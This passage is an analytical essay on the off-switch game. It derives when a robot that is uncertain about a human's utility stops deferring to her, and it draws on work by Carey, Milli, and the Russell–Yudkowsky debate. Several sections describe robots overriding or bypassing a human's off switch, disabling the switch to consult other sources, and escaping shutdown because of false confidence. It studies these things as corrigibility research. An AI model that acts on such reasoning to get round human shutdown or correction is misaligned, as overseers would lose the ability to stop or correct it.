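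The unpredictability of H's answer adds to R's incentive to ask because her answer can depend on U only where it could go either way. R learns very little from her answer if it can already tell that she will almost certainly press the switch, whatever U turns out to be. Dividing the variance of her answer, π(1 − π), by β gives π′, which also accounts for how strongly U sways her. In the running example, E[π(1 − π)] rises from 0.112 to 0.178 to 0.224 as β goes from 0.5 to 1 to 2, but E[π′] falls from 0.225 to 0.178 to 0.112 because the variance less than doubles each time β doubles. Since the variance can't exceed one quarter, E[π′] can't exceed 1/(4β), and it vanishes as β grows and H's choice approaches a coin flip.

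Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest reading E[π′] loosely as a measure of H's rationality. This works in the running example but can mislead when R is more confident. Suppose μ is 3 and σ is still 1. If H is rational, E[π′] is only 0.004, because her answer changes only at U = 0 and R thinks values near 0 are very unlikely. If β = 1, H is a worse judge, but E[π′] rises to 0.060 because noise spreads the slope of her choice curve into the range where R expects U to lie. Noise also makes her overrule R far more often, which raises |μ|Pr(C) from 0.004 to 0.208. Δ therefore falls from just above zero to −0.148.

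## The noise level at which acting or self-shutdown beats deferring

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show where deferring stops paying in three contour plots of Δ, for a negative μ, a μ of zero and a positive μ. Each plot has R's uncertainty σ along the bottom and H's choice noise β up the side, and a black line marks the points where Δ is zero. Below and to the right of the line, R is unsure of U and H is reliable, so R does better to defer. Above and to the left, R is nearly certain and H is erratic, so R does better to follow its own best guess. The plot for μ = 0 has no line, because deferring is optimal everywhere in it. (The caption has R indifferent between all three options in that case, which contradicts the main text. The main text is right.)

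The paper gives no formula for the line. Theorem 2 does give a condition for Δ to be positive, but it contains two averages of a logistic curve over a bell curve, and one has to compute those numerically. It is therefore a little surprising that the line itself has a short, exact formula. Agrawal and colleagues proved that if R's belief is Gaussian and H is Boltzmann-rational, Δ is at least zero exactly when

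|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

and is zero exactly when the two sides are equal. Solving for β gives the noise threshold:

β* = σ²/(2|μ|)

In the running example this is 1/2, which matches the break-even point in the earlier table. For a fixed μ, the black line is half a parabola that starts at the origin, and it rises more slowly the further μ is from zero. On the line R is indifferent, which Agrawal and colleagues count as deferring.

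### The proof

The proof uses negation symmetry to deal with negative μ, and then rewrites Δ so that its sign is easy to read off.

Negation symmetry is the result, mentioned earlier, that flipping R's belief around zero leaves Δ unchanged. Agrawal and colleagues prove it in an earlier version of their paper. Write V for the value of deferring under the original belief, E[π(U)U], and suppose that μ is positive. Under the flipped belief, deferring is worth E[−Uπ(−U)]. Since π(−U) = 1 − π(U) for a Boltzmann-rational H, this equals

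E[−U(1 − π(U))] = V − μ

Under the original belief, R's best alternative is to act, which is worth μ, so Δ is V − μ. Under the flipped belief, R's best alternative is self-shutdown, which is worth 0, so Δ is again V − μ.

It is therefore enough to consider μ of zero or more, where R compares deferring with acting:

1. R's gain from deferring rather than acting is E[−U(1 − π(U))]. For a Boltzmann-rational H, 1 − π(U) is 1/(1 + exp(U/β)), so

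Δ = −E[U/(1 + exp(U/β))]

2. Multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(−U/(2β)). The fraction becomes U · k(U) · exp(−U/(2β)), where

k(U) = 1/(exp(U/(2β)) + exp(−U/(2β)))

The function k is symmetric: it has the same value at U and −U.

3. Absorb the leftover factor exp(−U/(2β)) into R's bell curve. Multiplying a bell curve by an exponential gives another bell curve of the same width, moved sideways and multiplied by a positive constant. (One can check this by completing the square in the exponent.) Here the centre moves from μ to

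m = μ − σ²/(2β)

4. Apart from a positive constant, Δ is now minus the average of U · k(U) over a bell curve centred at m. The function U · k(U) is odd, which means that its value at −U is minus its value at U.

5. If m is zero, the contributions from U and −U cancel and Δ is zero. If m is positive, the bell curve is higher at each positive U than at the matching −U, so the average is positive and Δ is negative. If m is negative, the reverse holds and Δ is positive.

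Δ is positive exactly when μ is less than σ²/(2β). In the running example, m is −1 when β is 0.25, 0 when β is 0.5, and 0.5 when β is 1.

The average in step 4 also has a direct interpretation, though Agrawal and colleagues do not discuss it. By Bayes' rule, R's belief after H presses the switch is its original belief multiplied by the probability of a press at each U, then rescaled. This gives the product of k and the shifted bell curve. Therefore, m has the same sign as the value R would expect from the action after learning that H pressed the switch.

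When μ is positive, R defers exactly when a press would make the action's expected value negative. In the running example, R expects the action to be worth 1 before asking. After a press, it would expect about −0.33 if β = 0.25, but still 0.41 if β = 1. A robot past the threshold would therefore ignore a press if it could decide for itself after hearing H's answer.

### Comparing two judges, stake by stake

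The formula is simple because H becomes more reliable as the stake grows, in the same way that R's best guess does. The following comparison is derived from the model, not taken from Agrawal et al.

Whoever makes the decision, getting it right instead of wrong is worth |U|. If U is 3, allowing the action yields 3 and stopping it yields 0. If U is −3, stopping it yields 0 and allowing it yields −3. The incentive to defer is therefore

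Δ = E[|U| × (H's accuracy − R's accuracy)]

where accuracy means the probability of being right at the stake in question, and R's accuracy is that of its best guess.

At a stake of u, H is right with probability s(u/β), where s is the logistic curve. To find R's accuracy, suppose the stake is u but the sign is unknown, so U is either u or −u. R's bell curve is exp(2μu/σ²) times as high at u as at −u, and this ratio gives the odds that the action is good. R's best guess is that U has the same sign as μ, and this guess is right with probability s(2|μ|u/σ²).

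Both accuracies follow the logistic curve. H's depends on u/β, and R's depends on u/β*, where β* = σ²/(2|μ|). By R's own estimate, its best guess is therefore exactly as reliable as a Boltzmann-rational person whose choice noise is β*, so R should let H decide if her choices are less noisy than that.

The table shows the accuracies in the running example, where β* is 0.5.

| Stake | R's best guess | H with β = 0.25 | H with β = 0.5 | H with β = 1 |
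|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 62% |
| 1 | 88% | 98% | 88% | 73% |
| 2 | 98% | 99.97% | 98% | 88% |

H is a better judge than R at every stake when β = 0.25, and a worse one at every stake when β = 1. No combination of μ, σ and β makes H better at some stakes and R better at others. If one did, R would have to weigh gains at some stakes against losses at others, and the threshold would depend on how likely each stake is. Because none does, telling R the stake in advance would not change whether it defers.

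*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* similarly describes R's problem as a choice between trusting its own belief and trusting H. It represents the first option by the probability R assigns to the action being better, and the second by the probability that H is rational. With a Gaussian belief and a Boltzmann-rational H, both probabilities depend on the stake, but comparing them always gives the same result.

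At the threshold, H and R are wrong equally often but make different mistakes. In the running example with β = 0.5, each is wrong about 16% of the time. R's mistakes would all be harmful actions it carried out. H blocks a good action about 11% of the time and allows a harmful one about 5% of the time.

### Acting or shutting down

Once β is above β*, R's choice depends only on the sign of μ. The table gives the expected value of each option for three booking assistants, each with σ = 1 and working for an H with β = 1.

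| μ | Act | Defer | Self-shutdown | R's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.875 | 0 | Act |
| 0 | 0 | 0.207 | 0 | Defer |
| −1 | −1 | −0.125 | 0 | Self-shutdown |

The assistant with μ = 1 books the hotel without asking, and the one with μ = −1 switches itself off without proposing the booking. By negation symmetry, asking would lower the expected value by 0.125 in both cases. The threshold formula divides by zero when μ = 0, which corresponds to the earlier result that R defers at every finite β.

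Agrawal and colleagues summarise their theorem by writing that R prefers to act when |μ| is too large. This summary covers only positive μ, and they add in a footnote that a robot with the negated belief switches itself off.

When H has β = 1 and the robot has σ = 1, deferring is optimal while μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues' work on several robots, an advertising agent with μ = 0.48 expects a utility of 0.49 from asking its manager and 0.48 from launching the campaign. If μ were 0.52, it would launch without asking. The agent's behaviour changes abruptly at the threshold, but the choice makes very little difference to expected utility there.

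### How reliable H has to be

The threshold is easier to judge as an error rate than as a value of β, so the last two columns of the table show how often H must be right for R to be indifferent between deferring and acting. In every row, μ is 1.

| σ | R's probability that the action is good | β* | H's accuracy at a stake of 0.1 | H's accuracy at a stake of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 0.125 | 69% | 99.97% |
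| 1 | 84.1% | 0.5 | 55% | 88% |
| 2 | 69.1% | 2 | 51% | 62% |

The 99.97% in the top row is higher than R's 97.7% confidence that the action is good because the 97.7% is an average over all stakes, including small ones at which R can barely tell whether the action is good or bad. If the stake is 1, the action's value is either +1, which is R's mean, or −1, which is four standard deviations below it. R therefore thinks the action is good at odds of about 3,000 to 1, and H has to match those odds to be worth asking.

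In the bottom row, R's belief is spread so widely that values of +1 and −1 seem almost equally plausible. An H who is right only 62% of the time at a stake of 1 therefore judges as well as R.

### The toddler in the self-driving car

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduce human error with the example of a toddler alone in an autonomous car. This case belongs in the upper left corner of their plot for a positive μ, because σ is low (it is clear what the car should do) and β is high (the child is a poor judge of faults). They add that the argument for withholding the switch would clearly not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because it rests on the child's limited reasoning.

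Suppose that finishing the journey is worth 10 on average, with σ = 2. The noise threshold is 4/20 = 0.2. If the toddler has β = 10, she would stop about 27% of worthwhile journeys. Letting her decide lowers the expected value from 10 to about 7.4, so the car does much better by driving on. Most people would probably agree that it should.

A careful parent in the passenger seat, with β = 1, makes the wrong choice about once in 22,000 decisions at a stake of 10. But a β of 1 is still five times the threshold, so the car should bypass the parent too. By its own estimate, the car is even more reliable, with a less than 1 in 10²¹ chance that its best guess is wrong at the same stake.

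Few people would want that car. The toddler and the parent are on the same side of the threshold, but Δ, the gain from taking the switch away, is about 2.6 for the toddler and about 0.002 for the parent. The threshold depends only on the sign of Δ, so under it even a negligible gain is enough reason to remove human control. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a penalty for disabling the switch as a possible extension of the game. In this example, any penalty between 0.002 and 2.6 would lead the car to keep the parent's switch and still withhold one from the toddler.

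The example is also persuasive partly because a real car could ignore a toddler and still let someone else switch it off, such as a parent at home or a remote operator. The game has only one H, so its "act" option means no one can stop the car.

### A confident robot that is wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see it as sensible for a robot, R, to be willing to override a human, H, who makes mistakes. They write that if R knows exactly what H wants and thinks she may choose badly, it should take steps to prevent the mistake. Later work by Smitha Milli and colleagues supports the general point. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises that work as showing that when a human is not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on her inferred preferences can serve her better than one that follows her literal instructions.

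A problem with β* is that it depends on what R believes about U, whether or not the belief is true. Agrawal and colleagues note that their analysis never uses the action's actual utility. A robot whose σ is small because it has learned a great deal has the same threshold as one whose σ is equally small because of a programming error.

Suppose the car's brakes are failing and a broken sensor hides this. Continuing is now worth −100, but the car's belief still has μ = 10 and σ = 2. The parent smells burning and would certainly press the switch. The car has no reason to let that happen. It regards a value of −100 as practically impossible because that is 55 standard deviations below its mean. If it learned that the parent had pressed the switch, it would lower its estimate of the journey's value from 10 to about 6 and treat the press as a mistake.

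To an outside observer, the switch is worth having with the parent if the chance of such a fault is above about 1 in 50,000, because the switch loses 0.002 if the car is sound and saves 100 if the brakes are failing. With a toddler who presses it 27% of the time whether or not anything is wrong, the threshold is about 9%. These figures support both intuitions about the car, but the car's own belief leaves out the possibility of such a fault.

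*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a worked example of this problem. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns what a person wants by observing her behaviour. In Carey's example, a risky plan is worth either 2 or −50 to H, with equal probability, and a safe plan is worth 1. H knows which value is correct and can recommend a plan. There is a 10% chance that the robot has a sign error, which makes it believe the risky plan is worth either 2 or 54.

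The faulty robot chooses the risky plan whatever H recommends, because both values it considers possible are better than 1. This loses 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. No game can yield more than 2, so the expected value is negative however well H plays. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it. In terms of the off-switch game, the robot is sure that U is positive, so its noise threshold is zero.

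Carey then considers a robot that is hard-coded to shut down on command. H can now recommend the safe plan and order a shutdown if the robot ignores her, which raises the expected value of the game to 0.9. But the faulty robot avoids the situations in which the command works if it can. It expects H to choose at random up to 1% of the time and, because of its false certainty, treats even this small risk of a mistaken shutdown as a reason to escape her control.

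*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives an example of the same failure. A robot is convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream, but she asks for chocolate. The robot may conclude that she is biased against admitting to such plain tastes and serve vanilla anyway. If it does, her objections can't correct its belief, because it already explains them as errors.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They warn that an agent overconfident about utility will be hard to correct, and they ask designers to represent the agent's uncertainty accurately. The Alignment Forum post partly supports their view. It argues that an assistant that asks only when it is really in doubt is better than one that asks before every minor action, provided that its probabilities are calibrated, meaning they match how often it turns out to be right.

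Carey replies that this condition is too demanding to rely on. The robot would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter. Exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so designers would have to use approximations that are free of serious errors. A shutdown button is supposed to work when the other safeguards have failed, including the ones meant to make the robot's belief accurate. Carey would prefer a small, separately verified shutdown module that keeps working even if the rest of the system contains large errors.

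This seems the stronger position on whether to rely on the threshold for safety. The theorem is correct about when R expects to do better without H, and in the toddler's case R's expectation is probably right. But H most needs the switch when R's belief is badly wrong, and R cannot detect that from its own calculation.

Learning can also lower the threshold without any error. The LessWrong entry *updated deference* describes a robot that learns all it can about its goal by observing people and then has no further reason to defer to them. In the formula, σ shrinks towards zero while μ settles on some value other than zero, so β* shrinks towards zero too. R will then override even an H who almost never makes a mistake. This does little harm if R has learned the right value of U, but R will also override H if it has become confident in a wrong value.

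## How the robot's uncertainty trades off against the human's rationality

At the noise threshold, R's uncertainty exactly offsets H's errors. Solving the threshold formula for R's variance gives

σ² = 2β|μ|

If H becomes twice as noisy, R needs twice the variance to keep deferring, or an action whose expected value is half as far from zero. In the running example, R is indifferent between deferring and not deferring when β = 0.5. If β rises to 1, R is indifferent again at a variance of 2 (σ ≈ 1.41), or at μ = 0.5. Because the required variance is proportional to β, a fourfold rise in noise requires only a doubling of σ.

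The confidence at which R stops deferring depends on how large μ is compared with β. If μ is half of β, R stops deferring once it is more than 69% sure that the action is good. If μ is twice β, the threshold is 84%, and if μ is ten times β, it is 98.7%.

R can also become more confident without its belief narrowing. In Neth's hotel example, R's belief is equally wide in both versions, and Δ shrinks only because the mean rises from 10 to 40. For Gaussian beliefs with equal σ, the same change in μ would cut β* to a quarter of its value.

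### Does more uncertainty always mean more deference?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the more uncertain an agent is, the stronger its incentive to preserve its off switch. Agrawal and colleagues say much the same when they explain their threshold. The claim is right about whether R defers, at least for Gaussian beliefs. With μ held fixed, β* rises with σ, so more uncertainty can turn a robot that bypasses H into one that asks her, but never the reverse.

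It is not always right about the strength of the incentive. With a rational H, Δ does rise steadily with σ. With a noisy H it can fall first. The table takes μ = 1 and β = 0.25. (The figures come from averaging numerically over R's belief, not from the off-switch papers.)

| σ | Δ |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.018 |
| 0.3 | −0.023 |
| 0.5 | −0.020 |
| 0.71 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.059 |

A robot that is certain U is 1 loses 0.018 on average by asking, because H wrongly blocks the action 1.8% of the time. A slightly unsure robot loses more. If U is equally likely to be 0.7 or 1.3, the expected loss is 0.040 at 0.7 and 0.007 at 1.3, which averages 0.024. A little uncertainty therefore makes it more likely that U is closer to zero, where H more often blocks wrongly, but adds few harmful actions for her to stop. At σ = 0.3, R puts the chance of a harmful action at only about 1 in 2,300.

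The general condition comes from the curvature of the payoff. For positive μ, Δ is the average of g(U) = −U/(1 + exp(U/β)). When σ is small, this average is roughly

g(μ) + ½σ²g″(μ)

so a little uncertainty raises Δ where g curves upwards and lowers it where g curves downwards. Write x for U/β and s for the logistic curve, as before. Differentiating twice shows that g″ has the same sign as 2 − x(2s(x) − 1), which is positive near zero and turns negative at x ≈ 2.4. By negation symmetry, the result also covers negative μ. If |μ| is more than about 2.4 times β, the first bit of uncertainty makes Δ worse. In the table μ is four times β. With β = 0.5, μ would be only twice β, and Δ would rise from the start.

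Both terms in Theorem 2 depend on σ. Only one contains it explicitly, with σ² multiplying H's good judgement, but the averages in both terms also change with σ. As σ increases from 0 to 0.3, the gain from good judgement rises from 0 to 0.011, while the loss from random overruling rises from 0.018 to 0.033.

The dip is shallow and never changes the sign of Δ, so it doesn't affect what R does in the basic game. It could matter if designers added a penalty for disabling the switch. With a penalty of 0.02, the certain robot would leave the switch alone, while the one with σ = 0.3 would disable it.

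### Larger stakes and bundled decisions

Suppose R faces a decision with ten times the stakes of the running example and is just as sure about it, so that μ = 10 and σ = 10. The variance is 100 times as large but μ is only ten times as large, so β* rises from 0.5 to 5. In general, multiplying μ and σ by k multiplies β* by k. An assistant working for an H with β = 1 would book a single room without asking but consult her about a contract worth ten times as much, although the assistant is 84% sure in both cases.

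That seems a sensible way to divide the work, but it depends on H's β staying at 1 for the larger decision. If her noise grows in proportion to the stake, the advantage disappears.

R can also make a decision larger by bundling several actions into one proposal, which H must accept or reject as a whole. The effect depends on whether the actions tend to succeed and fail together:

- If the n actions are independent and each has mean μ and variance σ², the bundle has mean nμ and variance nσ². The n cancels, and β* does not change.
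- If they are perfectly correlated, the bundle has mean nμ and variance n²σ², so β* is n times as large.
- If every pair has correlation ρ, β* is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large.

Four bookings at the same hotel for the same traveller are almost perfectly correlated, since she will like either all of them or none. If each is worth 1 on average with σ = 1, the bundle has β* = 2. An H with β = 1 is too noisy for R to consult about any one booking, since asking would lose 0.125, but asking her once about all four gains about 0.24. So a robot that weighs its actions one at a time may never ask, even when one question about the general policy would be worthwhile.

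When the robot bundles four bookings for four unrelated travellers, β* stays at 0.5 but the incentive to defer shrinks. With a rational H, asking about the bookings separately adds 0.083 each, or 0.33 in total. Asking about the whole bundle adds only 0.017, because she can't reject one bad booking on its own and the four together are rarely bad enough to reject. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if utilities add up and a Boltzmann-rational H can approve any subset, the expected value is exactly what it would be if she ruled on each action separately.

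*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* argues that people make more mistakes about long, complicated plans than about single steps, and suggests that R ask only about actions small enough to check. If β grows with the size of the bundle, bundling independent actions favours bypassing H, and bundling correlated ones favours asking H only as long as β grows more slowly than n. One commenter on the post doubts that small steps are safe either, because someone approving individual bits sent over an internet connection would have no idea what the bits did, even though each is the simplest possible action.

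### How learning erodes deference

R's uncertainty is also something that R can reduce by gathering evidence. Suppose R starts with a variance of 4 and makes n independent observations of U, each with Gaussian noise of variance 4. Precisions (one over the variance) add up, so R's variance after n observations is 4/(n + 1). If its mean stays at 1 throughout, the threshold is

β* = 2/(n + 1)

| Observations | R's variance | β* | An H with β = 0.5 |
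|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | R defers |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | R defers |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | R is indifferent |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | R acts without asking |
| 19 | 0.2 | 0.1 | R acts without asking |

R overrules H from the fourth observation onward, even though H has not changed. At that point, R is still far from certain and assigns an 87% probability to the action being good.

The off-switch game treats R's uncertainty as given. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that learns what H wants from her noisy orders. In each round, H orders one of several actions. The robot uses the order to update its estimate of her preferences, then does whatever looks best, whether or not she ordered it. They prove that the best such robot behaves exactly like a fully obedient robot only if H is rational. In their simulations, with ten actions per round, the robot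 obeys less and less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are optimal.

Milli and colleagues also find that R can eventually gain more by disobeying a noisier H, but that the gain takes longer to arrive because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants. This complicates the trade-off because, if R learns only from H, β determines both how much uncertainty R needs for deference to be worthwhile and how quickly R loses that uncertainty.

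A rough calculation shows how the two effects combine. Suppose R begins with almost no opinion about U and receives reports of H's impressions, each with an error of standard deviation 1.8β, as in a Boltzmann-rational H's comparisons. After n reports, R's variance is about 3.3β²/n, which falls below the deference threshold of 2β|μ| once n exceeds about 1.6β/|μ|. If μ settles at 1, R stops deferring to an H with β = 0.5 after one report and to an H with β = 5 after nine. R defers to the less reliable human for longer because it learns from her more slowly. She loses this protection if R can learn about her preferences from another source.

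### The debate over fully updated deference

When a robot stops deferring because of what it has learned, critics of the off-switch approach call this "the problem of fully updated deference." The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange about it between Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Russell holds that a robot which starts from a weak prior and converges gradually will keep acting cautiously and asking permission. In his account of the off-switch game, the robot keeps deferring unless it is already certain what the human will decide. Yudkowsky replies that the robot will stop exploring well before it is certain, once it no longer expects to find evidence that would settle its remaining doubts. He argues that the robot can foresee this and will therefore defend itself in the meantime.

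The trade-off between uncertainty and rationality supports Yudkowsky's point about certainty. Russell's account holds for a rational H, but with a noisy H, deference ends when σ² falls to 2β|μ|, which can happen after a handful of observations. If the evidence runs out before then, the robot still defers to a sufficiently rational H. For example, a robot stuck at σ = 0.5 with μ = 1 would defer to an H whose β was below 0.125.

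It is less clear whether R would defend itself in advance. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a LessWrong post that reproduces MIRI's own explanation, describes an AI that works out where its learning will end and then ignores people who try to correct it. A Bayesian R can predict that σ will shrink but not which way μ will move, because it would already have adjusted μ to match any such prediction. In a one-round game, it therefore has no reason to act now on the confidence it will have later. That argument applies only if the robot loses something by being switched off before it has finished learning.

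R may also want H's information without wanting to let her decide. The 2022 post illustrates this with a comic dialogue in which an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People argue that it should let them shut it down because it doesn't know the colour. It asks them, learns that the colour is red, and goes ahead with its plan.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this weakness. In their game, H's decision is the only source of information about U, and they warn that if R had other sources, it might disable its switch, consult them, and then decide. In the running example with β = 0.25, deferring is worth 1.059, and a source that revealed the sign of U without error would be worth 1.083, so R would gain 0.024 by disabling the switch and using that source. If H were rational, the two options would be worth the same.

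Russell and Yudkowsky still disagree about whether R could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nobody can correct. Russell says this could happen only if the designers' prior gave the truth a probability of zero. Even then, he suggests, a robot whose utility function was 0.1% off would still deliver 99.9% of the achievable value, probably far more than people could manage alone. Yudkowsky expects any learning rule that people currently know how to state to converge on values very far from human ones. The deference threshold can't resolve this disagreement because it doesn't depend on whether R's belief is true.

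### What a designer loses by making the robot too uncertain

If R stops deferring once it is confident, a designer might try to keep it uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examine this idea in the last part of their analysis by imagining a designer, D, who programs R for a customer D has never met. D knows from market research how U varies across customers, and the variation is Gaussian. R will receive one observation of its customer's U, with Gaussian noise. D can make R less certain than it should be by programming it to treat the observation as noisier than it is.

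"The Off-Switch Game" reports that the average value R produces peaks when σ, the standard deviation of R's belief, matches that of the true posterior, the belief that a correct Bayesian update would give. Δ, R's incentive to defer, keeps rising with σ, so beyond the peak D can strengthen that incentive only by giving up value. The more actions R can choose from, the more value D gives up to reach a given Δ.

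The peak follows from how R chooses. R picks the option with the highest expected value according to its belief, and this is the option that does best on average only if the belief is accurate. The running example shows the losses on both sides:

- With β = 1, R should act. If D programs it with σ = 2 instead of 1, β* rises from 0.5 to 2, and R defers at a loss of 0.125.
- With β = 0.25, R should defer. If D programs it with σ = 0.5, β* falls to 0.125, and R acts at a loss of 0.059.

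Between these cases, inflation may cost nothing. If β is already below the true threshold, R is deferring anyway.

That changes when R must also decide what to propose. H can veto a bad proposal but cannot suggest a better one, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a completely uncertain R has no way to select the right action to propose. Suppose H is rational and the values of the available actions are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If R knows the values, it proposes the best action; if it is completely uncertain, it proposes one at random.

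| Actions available | Value if R knows which is best | Value if R picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.40 |

R's ignorance does no harm when there is only one possible action, because H's veto alone decides whether R takes it. With ten possible actions, about three quarters of the value is lost because of R's ignorance.

Partial inflation does harm in a different way, because it can let R's prior outweigh good evidence about what this human wants. If R has no prior reason to favour any action and discounts the evidence about all of them equally, it still ranks the best one first. But suppose that hotel A is worth 1 to the average customer and hotel B is worth 0, while R's observation of this customer suggests 0 for A and 3 for B. A robot that correctly gives equal weight to the population average and the observation values A at 0.5 and B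 at 1.5, and proposes B. If D has programmed it to give the observation only a tenth of the weight, it values A at 0.9 and B at 0.3, so it proposes A, even though this customer seems to want B.

Because of these losses, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers against underconfident agents as well as overconfident ones. Wängberg and colleagues describe the same result as a fine balance.

### Inflating uncertainty on purpose

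Keeping the off switch might still be worth some loss of value. Benavoli and colleagues leave open whether designers could use knowledge of human utility to build priors that inherently favour deferring to people. The trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality shows how uncertain such a prior would have to make the robot.

The self-driving car believes that μ = 10 and σ = 2, so it bypasses both the careful parent (β = 1) and the toddler (β = 10). It would defer to the parent only if σ were at least 4.5, and to the toddler only if σ were at least 14. A designer could therefore set σ to 5 to make the car defer to the parent but not the toddler. By the car's original estimate, this would lose only about 0.002 per journey.

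The same setting fails on a more valuable journey. If μ is 20, a σ of 5 gives a β* of 0.625, and the car bypasses the parent again. The better an action looks to R, the more the designer has to inflate σ, yet H would especially want to be able to stop an action that looks extremely good to R for a bad reason.

Learning also undoes the effect of inflating R's variance. If the designer multiplies the variance by five in the earlier learning example, β* becomes 10/(n + 1), and an H with β = 0.5 keeps the decision until the twentieth observation instead of the fourth. A fixed minimum for σ would stop this erosion, but R could still fail to defer when |μ| is large. To guarantee that R defers to people with noise up to some level β, the designer has to keep σ² at or above 2β|μ| for every action, however much R learns.

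At that point the designer has in effect hidden a rule, "defer to anyone at least this reliable", in R's beliefs, where it also distorts R's choice of what to propose. Writing the rule directly, as with the hard-coded shutdown that Carey considers, would leave R's beliefs accurate. But inflating R's uncertainty has one advantage over a direct rule, because R then expects to gain by deferring and has no incentive to get around the arrangement. Whether this advantage outweighs the distortion depends on how many actions R can choose from. It may well do so for a car that can only drive on or stop, but it seems not to for a general assistant, which has many more options.

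Milli and colleagues suggest that R can err towards obedience less wastefully if it has a richer model of what H might care about. In their simulations, a robot whose model includes irrelevant features obeys more than one with the correct model, and eventually gains as much from its autonomy. A robot whose model leaves out features that matter to H obeys less than it should, and can do worse than one that always obeys. Extra features make R uncertain about things it has not yet learned, and unlike a fixed minimum for σ, this uncertainty goes away when the evidence justifies it.

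They also propose a trial period in which R obeys H's first ten orders whatever it thinks of them. For each order, R checks whether it would have obeyed if that order were all it knew about her. A robot using their learning method should nearly always obey a first order if its model is adequate. If R often would have disobeyed, it concludes that its model is missing something and goes on obeying. In their simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary learner when features were missing and equally well when none were. However, the check would miss a feature that starts to matter only after the first ten orders.

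## Thresholds under other beliefs and other kinds of human error

The formula β* = σ²/(2|μ|) requires a Gaussian belief and a Boltzmann-rational H. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define Δ for any belief and any pattern of human choices, so one can recalculate the threshold when either assumption fails. The figures below are calculated from the model unless a source is named.

Suppose R thinks a booking is worth +10 to H with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise. The stake is 10 either way, so all that matters about H is the probability q that she is right at that stake. Acting is worth 9 − 1 = 8. Deferring is worth 9q − (1 − q) = 10q − 1, because H allows a good booking with probability q and a bad one with probability 1 − q. R should therefore defer if q is above 0.9, which is how often its own best guess is right. A Boltzmann-rational H is right at odds of exp(10/β) to 1. Setting these odds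 to 9 to 1 gives

β* = 10/ln 9 ≈ 4.6

The belief has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 6. For these values, the Gaussian formula would give a threshold of 2.25, about half the true one. A Gaussian belief with the same mean and standard deviation also makes the action about 91% likely to be good. But under the Gaussian belief, the odds that the action is good are 85 to 1 at a stake of 10, so H would have to be far more reliable at that stake to match R's best guess.

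### When the mean and variance are enough

In Neth's hotel example, U is uniformly distributed between −40 and 60, with a mean of 10 and a variance of 833. Its β* is about 43, compared with 41.7 for a Gaussian belief with the same mean and variance.

The two thresholds nearly agree, although the stakes at which R's best guess is reliable differ between the two beliefs. Under the uniform belief, a stake below 40 is as likely to be a loss as a gain, so R's guess is right only half the time. Above 40 the guess is certain to be right, because R rules out losses that large. A noisy H therefore judges better than R below 40 and worse above it. At the threshold, asking her gains about 2.4 on the small stakes and loses the same amount on the large ones. Telling R the stake in advance would then be worth 2.4, because R could ask only about the smaller stakes. With a Gaussian belief, knowing the stake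 would not change R's choice.

The thresholds are close because μ is small compared with σ. R then defers even to a very noisy H, whose choice curve is almost a straight line over the range that matters:

π(U) ≈ 1/2 + U/(4β)

Deferring is worth about μ/2 + (σ² + μ²)/(4β), which depends on the belief only through its mean and variance. β* is therefore close to σ²/(2|μ|) for any belief whose tails are not extreme.

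The shape of the robot's belief matters when the robot is more confident. In Neth's second version, U is uniform between −10 and 90, so the variance is the same but the mean is 40. The Gaussian formula gives a threshold of 10.4, but the true threshold is 6.6. The formula's answer is too high because a Gaussian belief allows for losses well beyond −10, which H could prevent, while the uniform belief rules them out.

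### Skewed beliefs and rare disasters

The table compares four beliefs that all have μ = 1 and σ = 1, like the running example.

| R's belief about U | Chance of harm | β* |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 (80%) or +3 (20%) | 0% | 0 |
| Heavy-tailed bell curve | 9% | 0.42 |
| Gaussian | 16% | 0.5 |
| +1.5 (80%) or −1 (20%) | 20% | 0.79 |

In the first row, R is uncertain only about how good the action is. There is no harm for H to prevent, so any noise makes asking her a loss. In the last row, R's belief is skewed the other way, and R tolerates more noise than the Gaussian formula allows.

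The heavy-tailed belief is a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives extreme values much more probability than a Gaussian does. Because σ is fixed, the extra probability in the tails is balanced by more probability near the mean, so R is more confident than under a Gaussian belief at ordinary stakes and less confident at high stakes. A Gaussian R becomes more confident in its best guess as the stake rises, but under the heavy-tailed belief the odds in favour of that guess peak at 34 to 1 for a stake of 1.4 and fall to about 2 to 1 for a stake of 10.

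Adding a rare disaster to an otherwise confident belief has a much larger effect. The self-driving car had μ = 10 and σ = 2, which gave it a β* of 0.2, so it bypassed even the careful parent. Suppose the car also believes there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hidden fault that would make continuing worth −100. Its mean barely changes, but its threshold rises to about 2.1. The car now defers to the parent (β = 1) but still bypasses the toddler (β = 10).

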